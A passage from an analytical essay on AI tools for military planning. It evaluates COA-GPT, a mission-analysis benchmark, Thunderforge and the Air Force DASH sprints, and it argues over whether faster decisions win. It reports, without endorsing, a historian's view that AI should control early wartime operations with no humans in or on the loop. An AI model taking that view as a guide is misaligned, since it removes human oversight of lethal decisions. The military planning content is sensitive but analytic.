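A language model can generate plans without training on the particular battle. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) of the US Army Research Laboratory tested this on the same river crossing. They gave GPT-4 Turbo a prompt containing the mission, the coordinates of four bridges, a list of all units and their positions, and short extracts of doctrine on manoeuvre, attack and defence. The model returned plans, each with a name, a short description and one order for each friendly unit. A user could then ask for changes in plain English.

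The test ran in a modified version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game, with 16 friendly units against 17 enemy ones. For each version of the system, the researchers generated five plans and ran each plan ten times. The text-only version outscored every reinforcement-learning rival on average. It generated each plan in seconds, whereas the strongest rival had needed those 112,000 battles. Human advice raised the scores and made them more consistent. The best version came within 3.4 per cent of the average score of a human expert, who played the scenario 15 times with mouse and keyboard.

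The result was striking for early 2024, but the test was narrow. The enemy units held fixed positions at the crossings, except for one aviation unit on a set patrol. The game is mostly deterministic, so fifty runs of five plans are closer to five tests than to fifty. The human advice was two instructions written in advance. One was to send both friendly aviation units against the enemy aviation unit, so some of the tactical skill in the improved plans came from the researchers. COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the other methods. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because its units kept to a single opening order, while the other programs and the human expert could react throughout the game.

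The researchers describe the plans as valid, but by a weaker standard than a staff would want. In the prompt, they told the model to explain why each of its plans was feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable, and they defined a complete plan as one in which every friendly unit had an order. They measured the game score and the losses on both sides, but not whether the model's explanations were true.

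In July 2026 the Army took COA-GPT beyond the game and to soldiers at Project Convergence Capstone 6, an exercise at Fort Irwin in California. Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes an experimental platform in which leaders at several levels can show the software what they intend by drawing on a shared map. Drawing is meant to avoid the ambiguity of typed instructions such as "go round the hill", which can mean two different routes. Researchers can also swap one AI model for another without rebuilding the system.

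The laboratory hopes to cut planning from days or hours to seconds. Its account was published on 24 July, five days before the exercise ended, and contains no measurements of speed, plan quality or losses. It lists questions for later work, including how such tools change the duties of a planning staff and which skills planners will then need. Tucker (2026) described a tool with a similar goal a month earlier in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, and reported continuing concerns about the power and governance of software agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

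### What language models leave out

Language models are now far stronger than GPT-4 Turbo, and a benchmark from October 2026 gives a better idea of how well they plan. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models on mission analysis, the step just before COA development, in which a staff works out what the problem is. Each of the ten invented crises came as a packet of ten to twelve documents, such as an order, intelligence summaries and legal annexes. Some reports were unconfirmed and some figures conflicted, as in a real headquarters. The models had to write briefs of at most 3,000 words, and another language model graded the briefs against 1,257 requirements that planning experts had written for the ten crises.

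The best model got 62 per cent of the items right. Across the main group of sixteen models, the briefs included 58 per cent of the required points that a single document stated outright, 49 per cent of those that a reader had to assemble from several facts, and 33 per cent of those that a planner had to infer. Models did well on constraints. They did worst at identifying what the commander still needed to know and which decisions lay ahead. A COA depends on these parts of the analysis if events unfold unexpectedly.

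About 60 per cent of the missed points were omissions. In one case, a packet named seven partner governments in a table. The brief cited that table three times but mentioned only "willing regional partners". The phrase was not false, but an officer relying on it to arrange overflight rights would not know whom to call. The briefs also contained about four outright mistakes each, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. Giving the models more time to reason made little consistent difference.

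Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not ask human planners to write briefs from the same packets, so it is unclear whether a good staff would score above or below 62 per cent. Four qualified planners who graded a sample of the items agreed with each other only moderately, and the grading model agreed with their majority 78 per cent of the time. The pattern of omissions is more reliable than the exact scores because it barely changed between models. Most of the team work for Scale AI, which sells planning software built on such models and had no obvious reason to make them look weak.

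A content filter cut off nine of the briefs that Claude Fable 5.1 was writing, including every brief for one of the crises. A headquarters that relied on that model alone would have had no analysis of that crisis. The section on escalation discusses whether language models also lean towards escalation.

### A language model proposes and a program checks

These methods have different weaknesses, so developers combine them. In the diversion problem, a language model could read the airfield messages and the jamming schedule, which were written for human readers, and turn them into capacities and opening times. The solver would then do the arithmetic, which language models do less reliably. A simulator could project how the solver's plan would unfold, and the language model could explain the plan to the commander.

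The division of labour fails if the language model leaves out the jamming schedule. The solver then returns the 80-minute plan, and any checker that uses the same list of constraints will pass it, because it can only detect violations of rules on that list. Omission was the most common failure in the mission-analysis benchmark. It would be better for the checker to take its constraints directly from the units responsible for them, or for a person to confirm the list before the solver runs.

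Huang and colleagues built one of the more complete publicly documented hybrids. One agent proposes routes, another estimates their likely success, losses and duration, and a planner assigns actions and times to each aircraft. A program then tests the plan against fixed rules. If the plan breaks a rule, the program sends the details to the planner, which repairs that part and tries again. The finished plan goes into the simulator, where the attackers must follow it exactly while the defenders adapt.

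Against a simple opponent, the full system succeeded in 86 per cent of missions, compared with 72 per cent for a single language model that wrote the whole plan in one step. Average aircraft losses were 1.33 with the full system and 2.28 with the single model. When the researchers removed the route-finding agent, success dropped to 65 per cent, below the single model, so adding agents does not help by itself. Against a tougher, predictive opponent, the full system succeeded in 61 per cent of missions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 49 per cent. All the tests used a flat map and battles of at most 20 simulated seconds, without cyber or space forces.

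The same researchers had a language model, human experts and the simulator each rank seven plans. The experts' order matched the simulator's except that they swapped the top two. The language model and the simulator ranked the same plan first, but the language model ranked another plan fourth because it read well, while the simulator ranked it sixth because it involved flying into heavy fire. Seven plans are too few to settle much, and the simulator's ranking is not ground truth. Still, the results are a reason not to let a language model judge plans from their text alone.

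Other groups divide the work similarly. MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed a planner for search-and-rescue drones that first identifies the key information for a flight, then generates a route meant to comply with regional regulations.

Park and colleagues propose a hybrid system for a whole army staff that follows the steps of doctrine. They reject a single model that turns raw data into a plan, because a commander could not see how it got there. In their design, a language model extracts tasks from the written order, other models process images and speech, and a wargame compares friendly COAs with the enemy's most likely one. The wargame would treat units as symbols with a combat-power index at the top levels of command, and would represent single vehicles and weapons at battalion level.

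The system would use the enemy's doctrine and the terrain to estimate where unseen units probably are, for example by placing artillery behind high ground. To keep guesses from looking like facts, the map would show observed units in solid lines and estimated ones in dashed lines. The estimates would be wrong if the enemy departed from doctrine, but the planner would still see which symbols were estimates.

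Park and colleagues also state that, with good data on routes and forces, current AI can generate all possible courses of action. They offer no experimental evidence, and even a small assignment problem has so many combinations that the claim is doubtful. They present a design and leave its validation to future work.

### Thunderforge and the 36 per cent

Thunderforge is the best-known American attempt to bring such a hybrid into large headquarters. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, awarded Scale AI a prototype contract for it in March 2025. Microsoft supplies language models, and the defence company Anduril supplies its Lattice software, which includes modelling and simulation. The first users were Indo-Pacific Command and European Command. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming*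 lists the intended functions, including summarising large volumes of information, drafting operations plans and orders, wargaming COAs automatically, and comparing their advantages and risks.

Those functions cover most of the steps of joint planning. Several agents, each acting as a kind of digital staff officer, examine a plan from the viewpoint of different domains and flag weaknesses that human planners may have missed. beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, an extract from an IEEE Spectrum article, explains why the project team also wants links to military simulations. Bryce Goodman, who leads the project for DIU, warned that a language model might present a convincing plan that sends a warship straight through Australia. A map check would catch that error, but it would not address Goodman's broader concern about plans that seem thoughtful until someone examines the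 reasoning and finds it incoherent.

Indo-Pacific Command tried some of the functions in a tabletop exercise in June 2025. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* describes the command's plan to use Thunderforge in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. Scale AI has more ambitious plans for agents, which it writes "will be designed to" run thousands of physics-based simulations overnight to test assumptions and validate COAs.

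The most quoted result is a time saving of 36 per cent. *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a Scale AI advertisement on Defense One's website, applies the figure to "strategic and operational planning time" in general. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary on Newsroom America of a Breaking Defense item about the same Scale AI eBook, reports more narrowly that planning teams completed mission analysis 36 per cent faster, with output as good as that of control groups or better, in independent tests by "a leading defense research organization".

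The difference is large, because mission analysis is only one of seven steps. If it takes a quarter of a staff's planning time, a 36 per cent saving shortens the whole process by 9 per cent. That could still be worthwhile, since Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues at Scale AI estimate that a planning team needs a week or more to write a mission analysis brief, and 36 per cent of seven days is about two and a half days.

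A test with control groups would also be stronger evidence than most claims about planning software have. But neither promotional text identifies which organisation ran it, how many teams took part, what problem they worked on or who judged the quality of the output, and the study does not appear to be public. The narrower version also does not cover COAs. A staff that finishes its mission analysis early must still produce a plan, and the 36 per cent figure does not measure whether that plan would work.

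## What makes a course of action valid: the Air Force experiments

Since 2025 the US Air Force has run experiments to measure whether plans would work. It calls them Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the best-known result, 97 per cent of one program's plans were valid, compared with 48 per cent of the plans people made.

A course of action is valid if a stated assessor, applying a stated standard, judges that it would work and breaks no constraint. The definition includes the assessor because the same plan can pass or fail depending on what the assessor knows. An officer would pass the 80-minute diversion plan in the previous section unless they had seen the jamming schedule. Validity is only a minimum requirement, since one valid plan may burn more fuel or risk more lives than another.

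Each of the first three sprints tested software for one of the thirteen decisions in the Transformational Model. Battle managers first fight a simulated battle with the tools they use at their home stations, while developers watch. This gives the Air Force a baseline. The developers then spend about two weeks writing software, and the battle managers try it in similar scenarios. DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* (2025) reports that the battle managers give developers comments throughout, so the tools improve during the event. The invitation to the first sprint, the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Information (RFI) for Transformational Model* (2025), lists speed, correctness, completeness and user experience as the measures. The laboratory also wanted to know how many chances to act the team missed and how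 confident the battle managers were in the answers.

### DASH-1: seven times faster

The first sprint took place in Las Vegas in April 2025. Its task was "perceive actionable entity", which meant deciding whether and how to act on an object such as the transmitter beside the helicopters' route.

Four companies and a team of Air Force programmers wrote the tools, and American and Canadian air battle managers used them. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), the service's official account, reports that the average time to reach a decision fell by a factor of seven with the tools. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the people working alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who then led the Air Force team behind the sprints, said that machine errors were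 "on par with human error".

If that phrase refers to the rate of errors, the software also produced about three times as many bad options. For example, if a crew wrote eight good options and two bad ones, the software would write twenty-four good ones and six bad ones, and someone would have to identify the bad ones.

The order of the runs also favoured the software. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes a staff that fought one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. By the second run, the crews had practised and had spent days explaining their work to developers. A final run without the tools would have separated the effects of practice and software, but the published accounts mention none. Practice may explain part of the sevenfold gain but is unlikely to explain all of it. Cannon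 called the figures an initial analysis.

### DASH-2: ten options in eight seconds

In July 2025 six companies and one military team wrote software for "match effectors", the task of choosing the best available weapon or unit for a given target. The options included aircraft, Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber capabilities. The software's output often included reasons for its ranking.

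Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team, gave the most quoted figures. People produced three options in about 16 minutes, and the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) puts this at a 400-fold difference in the rate of options. Colonel Ohlund, who had succeeded Cannon, gave different figures in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). He said the software made recommendations sixteen times faster and produced thirty times as many. Claude's numbers imply 120 times faster and just over three times as many. The two officers may have been describing different tools or different parts of the task, but the accounts do not explain the gap. They support the claim that the software was much faster, but not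 any particular multiple.

Officials also described the quality of the options in three ways.

| Statement about DASH-2 | Who made it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Software error rates were commensurate with human error | Ohlund | The human error rate |
| One company's recommendations were about 70 per cent valid, and a single fix would have raised this above 90 per cent | Ohlund | The rates for the other six teams |
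| The options "weren't necessarily completely viable" | Claude | How many failed |

All three can be true if battle managers under the same workload also got about three options in ten wrong. Software whose options were 70 per cent valid would then match them and still produce many plans that failed. The U.S. Department of War's official summary, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), describes accuracy as "on par with human performance" but leaves out Claude's warning, so a reader could easily take "on par" to mean "good".

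The figure of more than 90 per cent is a projection of what the score would have been without the flaw. The person who calculated it found the flaw afterwards, when they already knew which answers were wrong, and nobody would know that in a war.

The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports an example of the errors from Claude. The software matched an infrared-guided weapon to a target in cloudy weather, although cloud can block an infrared sensor's view of the target. As with the missing jamming schedule, the error may look normal on the screen.

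Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosted the sprints, told DefenseScoop that some wrong answers arose because the Air Force had not supplied weather data. A person would consider the weather without being told, but the missing data makes the errors harder to blame on the algorithm. The distinction hardly matters to a commander, because the weapon would miss in either case. Claude also pointed to the schedule, saying that two weeks of coding left no time for checks and balances and that a system for real use would take longer to build.

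### DASH-3: 97 per cent against 48

The third sprint, in September 2025, tested the generation of whole courses of action. BidNet Direct, which carries the call to industry, describes the output as a "web of events" that covers everything the main units and their supporters must do, including where they end up afterwards. For example, a bomber might approach its target from several directions, and each direction would need different tankers, jamming and cyber support. Seven teams took part again, this time with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. Their tasks included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base, investigating a strange radio signal and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

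Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took about 19 minutes to generate courses of action, and that 48 per cent of their options were "viable and tactically valid". The software took under a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options met that standard.

That compares the best of several tools with the people's overall performance. The Air Force has not published the scores of the other tools or of the best human crew. Picking the top scorer also tends to overstate how good it is. If seven tools each had a true rate of 80 per cent, and assessors marked 20 plans from each, the top score would average about 91 per cent through luck alone. Luck of that size cannot explain a gap of 49 points, but it is a reason to expect the winning tool to do somewhat worse next time.

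Ohlund raised several other caveats in an interview with Breaking Defense. The organisers deliberately took the operators outside their normal training, gave them an hour for problems that spanned several domains, and kept them under pressure. Most knew air operations best, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators also worked with unclassified approximations of the networks and performance data they knew, because getting new software approved for classified systems could have taken months.

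His replies are reasonable up to a point. War is stressful, and officers will face problems they have not trained for. People and software received the same briefing, about 20 pages that ranged from the commander's intent to spreadsheets of missiles and jammers. Many of the people forgot or misremembered parts of it when time ran short, and Ohlund commented that "the computer does not forget". That is a real advantage, but a headquarters facing a problem in electronic warfare would normally ask an electronic-warfare officer, so 48 per cent is a poor estimate of what a full staff would achieve.

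The winning company had also done a great deal of work in advance. Ohlund said it had normalised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The 97 per cent is therefore partly due to human work, and the "under one minute" excludes the time that work took. People would have to repeat some of it whenever the data or the guidance changed.

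Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, meaning outputs that a model makes up, but a plan can fail without them. The weapon in the clouds existed and was available, and the plan would still have failed. DASH-3 did little to test weather either, because the simulation could not fully include it and people introduced closed airfields and delays by hand. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began as a sceptic, found that the tools saved time and described some of their outputs as "about 80% solutions", a good start for a person to build on. Whether an assessor would count an 80 per cent solution as valid depends on the standard.

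### Who marked the plans

The Air Force evaluated the plans, according to Breaking Defense. The public accounts do not state who the assessors were, how many there were or what standard they used. The calls to industry for the second sprint (on BidNet Direct) and the third list correctness and completeness among the measures, but neither defines validity.

The accounts also do not mention whether the assessors knew who or what had written each plan. Even if they were not told, they could often have guessed from the layout, because a tired crew may leave out a tanker that any colleague would assume, while a program fills in every box. An officer who distrusted the software might then mark its plans harshly. Retyping all the plans in one format and having two assessors mark each one separately would partly remedy this. The assessors' rate of agreement would also show how far validity was a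 matter of opinion. In the benchmark described earlier, the four planners who graded mission-analysis briefs agreed only moderately.

No full report on any of the sprints appears to be public. The government probably has a fuller record, because the Air Force's human-performance researchers collected data on operators' performance, workload and teamwork in DASH-2. The Air Force Research Laboratory's earlier *Request for Information (RFI) for DAF Generate Battle COAs Sprint Week* (2024) offered the results of a planned sprint to participants and government officials, but not to the public.

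The organisers also describe the purpose more modestly than the headlines do. Finney told DefenseScoop that the aim was to show objectively that the process was better, not that one vendor was better than another. His director of operations, Lieutenant Colonel Wesley Schultz, contrasted the sprints with a test, which people enter "expecting to pass". The Air Force uses the findings to write requirements for future software. A rough comparison may be enough for that purpose, but it is a weaker basis for claims about how people and machines compare, especially when the service that judges the plans also wants to buy the tools.

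DASH-3 compared machines alone with people alone, although the sprints are about human-machine teams. The result supports the claim that well-prepared software can beat hurried, partly trained crews at unfamiliar planning. It does not show how often those crews would choose a valid plan after using the software, and that figure would matter more than the 97 per cent.

### Ten options on one screen

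A validity rate describes one option at a time, but the battle manager sees a menu. If a fraction *p* of options is valid and errors are independent, the chance that all ten are valid is *p*¹⁰:

0.97¹⁰ = 0.74

0.70¹⁰ = 0.03

About one menu in four contains at least one bad plan at the rate of the best DASH-3 tool, and nearly every menu does at 70 per cent. The promised fix in DASH-2 would have left a bad plan in about two menus out of three.

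Errors in these tools are probably not independent. A program that doesn't account for cloud will make the same error in every option that relies on an infrared sensor. In the extreme case, one cause makes all ten options succeed or fail together.

| Options that are valid | Average number of bad options in ten | All ten valid, independent errors | All ten valid, one shared cause | None valid, one shared cause |
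|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.3 | 74% | 97% | 3% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% | 90% | 10% |
| 70% | 3 | 3% | 70% | 30% |

Shared errors make it more likely that every option on a menu is valid, but also that none is. If each option has a 70 per cent chance of being valid and errors are independent, all ten options on a menu would fail about six times in a million. If errors have a single shared cause, all ten would fail three times in ten, and comparing them would not reveal the failure because they would be consistent with each other. Real menus fall somewhere between these extremes, and the published results do not show where.

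### When checking takes longer than planning

Claude concluded from DASH-2 that a person would have to check the options for the foreseeable future, and the eight seconds do not include the time for those checks. If an officer needs two minutes to check fuel, weather, timing and permissions for one option, ten options take 20 minutes, longer than the 16 minutes the crew took to write three. To break even, the officer would have to check each option in about 95 seconds. This comparison assumes that the crew checked its own three options while writing them.

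The officer could instead check the options in order and stop at the first valid one. If each option independently has a 70 per cent chance of being valid, this takes an average of 1.4 checks, or just under three minutes. This saves a lot of time, but the officer gives up comparing valid options, which was one reason for generating ten.

Longer lists make the problem worse. Two companies in DASH-2 each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A crew working through about 300 solutions per problem in that hour would have roughly 0.6 seconds for each solution. Nobody can read that fast, so people depend on the software's ranking. The ranking uses the same data as the plans, so if the data leave out the clouds, the software may rank the infrared weapon first.

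Software can do some of the checking if it has the missing constraint, but the rest depends on the officer's knowledge. Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* for starting with narrow uses, where operators still have a fair sense of what the answer should look like and can second-guess the machine.

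DASH-3 understandably did the opposite. An airman with no experience of electronic warfare will write poor jamming plans and will also struggle to spot a poor one on the screen, so human checks may be weakest on the problems where software outperforms people the most. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, a battle manager at DASH-2, told DefenseScoop that he thought such a tool was needed because he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. The section on automation bias covers why even well-trained reviewers miss errors.

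### MASH and the July 2026 sprint

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the functions from the first three sprints in a Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH). Each simulation used three programs from different teams, one for each function, and a government-owned "orchestrator" passed data between them. Space Force personnel worked alongside the air battle managers for the first time, and four allied nations observed.

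Connecting the tools saves people from retyping one program's output into the next, but it also lets errors accumulate. If three programs are each right 97 per cent of the time, their errors are independent and nobody corrects them along the way, all three will be right for 91 per cent of final plans. If each program is right 90 per cent of the time, the figure is 73 per cent.

The published result is about speed. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said that one tasking had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool they completed five or six. By then his team had also had a week's practice. The operators served as "expert evaluators" of the software while its developers sat directly behind them and made changes in response to their comments. That is a good way to improve a program,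 but it meant the evaluators were helping to build what they were judging. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that analysis was continuing and that early trends mirrored the previous gains in speed, but he gave no validity rate.

The latest sprint, in July 2026, had a crew led by a Space Force officer. The call for proposals, reproduced in G2Xchange's *Call 02 DASH* (2026), targeted a function named "posture and sustain assets". But a caption in U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) describes tools that recommend actions on targets and generate courses of action, so the event may have covered more than the call. New software measured the baseline runs and the runs with companies' tools in real time, so operators and developers could compare them immediately. Henley's official account, *DAF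 accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, contains no figures for speed or validity.

Ohlund said there that future experiments would present ambiguous problems, in which officers must weigh trade-offs and no answer is perfect. These problems are more like the decisions commanders face, but the answers are harder to assess. An assessor can establish that a helicopter would run out of fuel, but two competent assessors may disagree about whether saving the pilot justifies a one-in-five risk of losing the crew sent to rescue her. Unless the Air Force sets the standard before the plans come in, one assessor could judge a plan valid and the other judge it invalid.

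## Decision superiority: does deciding faster win?

The Air Force runs its sprints because it expects faster planning to help win battles. American doctrine has called this idea "decision superiority" since 2000, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Vision 2020*, a statement of how US forces should fight, presented it as the key to dominance in any conflict. DVIDS, the Pentagon's media service, summarised the term as turning superior information into better decisions, and making and carrying them out faster than an enemy can react. Officers also call it decision advantage. Sixteenth Air Force's *Decision Superiority Through Joint All-Domain Command and Control* describes it as the ultimate purpose of JADC2.

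Decision superiority requires enough information, speed and good judgement to beat a particular opponent, so measuring speed alone is not enough to assess it. A commander with information superiority, which means knowing more than the opponent, may know exactly where a downed pilot is and still hesitate until dawn. A headquarters could order helicopters off in four minutes but send them up a valley full of missiles. Good judgement, the ability to weigh aims against risks, is not enough either if the order comes too late.

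Some definitions of decision superiority barely address the quality of decisions. *The Heart of Decision Superiority*, from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, lists better awareness, a more efficient process and greater adaptability, which together allow a force to decide faster than an opponent can react. The definition does not require the decisions themselves to be better.

The case for AI as a source of decision superiority needs four premises:

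1. Sound decisions bring a military advantage if they come earlier.
2. Deciding is now a bottleneck.
3. AI shortens it without lowering the quality of decisions.
4. The opponent cannot cancel the gain.

### Boyd's loop

Much of the argument for speed goes back to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot who described combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, known as the OODA loop. In the rescue, a drone observes a transmitter. The battle manager orients by working out that it is probably a jammer and what the enemy intends to do with it. The commander decides to jam it, a fighter crew acts, and the drone observes the result. A side that completes the cycle sooner can change the situation while its opponent is still responding to the old one.

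Boyd used the phrase "OODA loop" from at least the mid-1970s but sketched the loop only in the early 1990s, according to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*. He never published most of his theory and left mainly lecture slides (INFORMS, 2010). Others often reduce his theory to the slogan "the shorter OODA loop always wins".

The slogan leaves out most of orientation, the beliefs and experience through which people interpret what they see. Boyd often recommended speed, according to a study quoted in TaoSecurity's *Not So Fast! Boyd OODA Looping Is More Than Speed* (2015), but he also used the loop to explain how organisms learn and adapt. A commander who reacts quickly but is constantly surprised has not learned anything about the opponent.

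Faulty orientation can also distort the next observation. Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* calls this "incestuous amplification". For example, a staff that believes every transmitter in the valley is a jammer might jam a village telephone mast, see the helicopters pass safely, and count this as confirmation. A faster loop would only let them repeat the mistake more often.

The slogan also does not distinguish absolute from relative speed. Tremblay made the same complaint about US Marine Corps training in *Shaping and Adapting*. A commander who needs one hour to decide already has the initiative against an opponent who needs three, so cutting the hour to a minute may add little.

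### An early plan against a better one

The first premise is easiest to defend when there is a deadline. If the helicopters must leave by 0200 to get home before dawn, a fair plan at 0150 is better than an excellent one at 0230. An interviewee in Defense One's *Military seeks to disrupt the enemy's decision cycle* (2010) went further, arguing that a side acting faster on an "80 percent solution" would probably outmanoeuvre a slower side with better decisions, because those decisions would lag behind events.

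Suppose an 80 per cent solution is a plan with an 80 per cent chance of success, and the fast side can try twice while the slow side tries once with a 95 per cent plan. The fast side's chance of succeeding at least once is

1 − 0.2² = 0.96

The two quick attempts are slightly better than the careful one, provided the fast side survives its first failure and the second attempt doesn't fail for the same reason. If the fast side loses its only helicopter in the first attempt, or both attempts rest on the same wrong belief about the valley, the chance of success stays at 80 per cent. The premise therefore works well for low-stakes, reversible actions such as moving a drone, and less well for irreversible ones. The Modern War Institute's *Modern War Journal* (2026), published at West Point, similarly warns that "speed absent judgment creates strategic risk".

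Advocates reply that planning quickly does not oblige anyone to act early. If a plan takes one minute instead of 19, the commander can use the 18 minutes saved to wait for another drone pass, make a better decision and still meet the 0200 deadline. This is probably the best argument for planning software, but it depends on commanders being willing to wait.

### Nineteen minutes out of sixty

Writers often support the second premise by citing shorter military decision cycles. PLA Daily (2021), the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), puts the OODA cycle at about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003. It adds that by 2020, drones in Nagorno-Karabakh could find and strike targets almost in real time. It concludes that decisions based only on a commander's experience have become too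 slow.

The article does not explain who measured these cycles or how. The reported times can't all cover the whole planning process, because the US air tasking cycle still nominally lasted 72 hours in 2020. The shorter ones probably run from finding a fleeting target to hitting it. The figures show that some strikes became much faster before modern AI, but not that human decisions are now the main delay.

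The history of automation offers a better argument. In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) describe how machines first took over much of the acting, through vehicles and long-range weapons, and then much of the observing, through sensors and networks. Each step put more strain on the people who had to interpret the results and decide. On this account, interpretation and decision are the bottleneck, though speeding up one stage tends to move the bottleneck to another.

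The effect of faster planning depends on how much of the whole cycle planning takes up. Suppose an air strike takes 60 minutes from the first report to the bombing, and planning takes 19 of them, about what crews needed in the third Air Force sprint. If software cuts planning to one minute and the other steps take as long as before, the strike still takes 42 minutes.

| Stage | Before | Faster planning | Faster planning and data fusion |
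|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting and combining reports | 15 min | 15 min | 5 min |
| Planning | 19 min | 1 min | 1 min |
| Commander's approval | 6 min | 6 min | 6 min |
| Flight to the target | 20 min | 20 min | 20 min |
| Whole cycle | 60 min | 42 min | 32 min |
| Gain in speed | | 1.4 times | 1.9 times |

Planning becomes 19 times faster, but the whole cycle drops only from 60 minutes to 42, which makes it 1.4 times faster. Even instant planning would still leave a 41-minute cycle, less than 1.5 times faster than the original. If an officer spends ten minutes checking the software's plan, the cycle takes 52 minutes and is only 1.15 times faster than the original.

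CSET quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, as saying that AI can turn processes that take hours, and sometimes days, into seconds. That may be true of particular processes without being true of the whole operation.

Advocates can fairly answer that AI speeds up other stages besides planning, as in the table's last column, and that planning takes up a larger share of some cycles. But once software has shortened the first two stages, only the flight and the commander's six-minute approval are left to shorten. The aircraft cannot fly much faster, so anyone who wants a shorter cycle will consider cutting the approval time.

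In *The Evolution of the Loop*, an essay on the US Army's Mad Scientist blog (2026), Giordano and Annett call this shrinking interval between sensing and acting "cognitive compression" and say it makes meaningful human intervention harder. Watson (2026), in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, adds that a commander can keep full formal authority while software increasingly determines which courses of action look feasible in the time available.

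### Cheaper prediction, costlier judgement

The Air Force sprints give the third premise its best experimental support, because the best tool in the third sprint was faster than the crews and its courses of action were more often valid. American commanders make the same case from experience. Cooper said during the Iran war that AI helps leaders sift vast amounts of data and "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react" (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). US officials also say that Maven prevented Iranian forces from rebuilding by choosing new targets quickly.

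Goldfarb and Lindsay's objection starts from economics. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a transmitter is a jammer. Judgement means determining how much each possible result matters. Just as people want more butter when bread becomes cheaper, organisations need more judgement to make use of prediction when it becomes easier.

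Suppose software estimates that a rescue has probability *p* of success. Let *V* be the value the commander places on saving the pilot and *L* the loss if the mission fails. If calling off the rescue counts as zero, launching is worthwhile when

pV > (1 − p)L, or p > L ÷ (V + L)

If *p* is 85 per cent, a commander who thinks failure would be four times as bad as success would be good should launch, because the threshold is 80 per cent. If the commander thinks failure would be nine times as bad, the threshold rises to 90 per cent and the commander should not launch. Better sensors might raise the estimate of *p* to 88 per cent, but they could not show whether the right ratio is four or nine. If the software offers ten plans with different risks, the commander has to make this judgement for each one.

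*Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018), which provides an economic model behind the argument, found that prediction and judgement complement each other only as long as judgement is not too difficult. Goldfarb and Lindsay also accept that machines can replace people where someone can specify the judgement in advance. They expect this in logistics and administration, where data are plentiful and goals are clear. In strategy, data are scarce and goals are unclear, so people keep the advantage. Clear goals with poor data are dangerous because a machine may pursue its goal against the wrong target.

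They put military planning in a fourth group, where data is plentiful but judgement is difficult. They expect software to help there, as long as people work hard to guide and audit it. In the diversion problem, for example, someone had to choose the solver's goal.

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), Lindsay argues that commercial AI succeeds partly because of institutions that may be missing in war. A navigation app, for example, benefits from stable roads, agreed maps and drivers who have no reason to deceive it.

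Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote in 2020 that machines lack any understanding of why their predictions matter. Today's language models can generate reasons why a rescue matters and ways to weigh a pilot's life against a crew's, so the line between prediction and judgement is less clear than it was. A model can also predict what a commander would choose, but the commander is still accountable for the result, and two commanders may reasonably choose differently.

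In *Humanity's Last Order*, the military historian James Lacey (2026) rejects even this division of work for wars after 2030. He expects AI to control military operations entirely, at least in the decisive early engagements. He argues that any country that keeps people "in the loop" (approving actions) or "on the loop" (supervising them) will lose. His argument depends on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every cognitive task at least as well as people.

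Lacey's case for speed relies partly on the official's estimate in Manson's book that Maven and Claude together made targeting fifty times faster. Lacey also thinks officers will need a deeper understanding of war than ever, because their intent will guide the machines. Officers would then exercise their judgement before the battle, which works only if they can foresee the choices that matter.

### "Intelligentized" warfare

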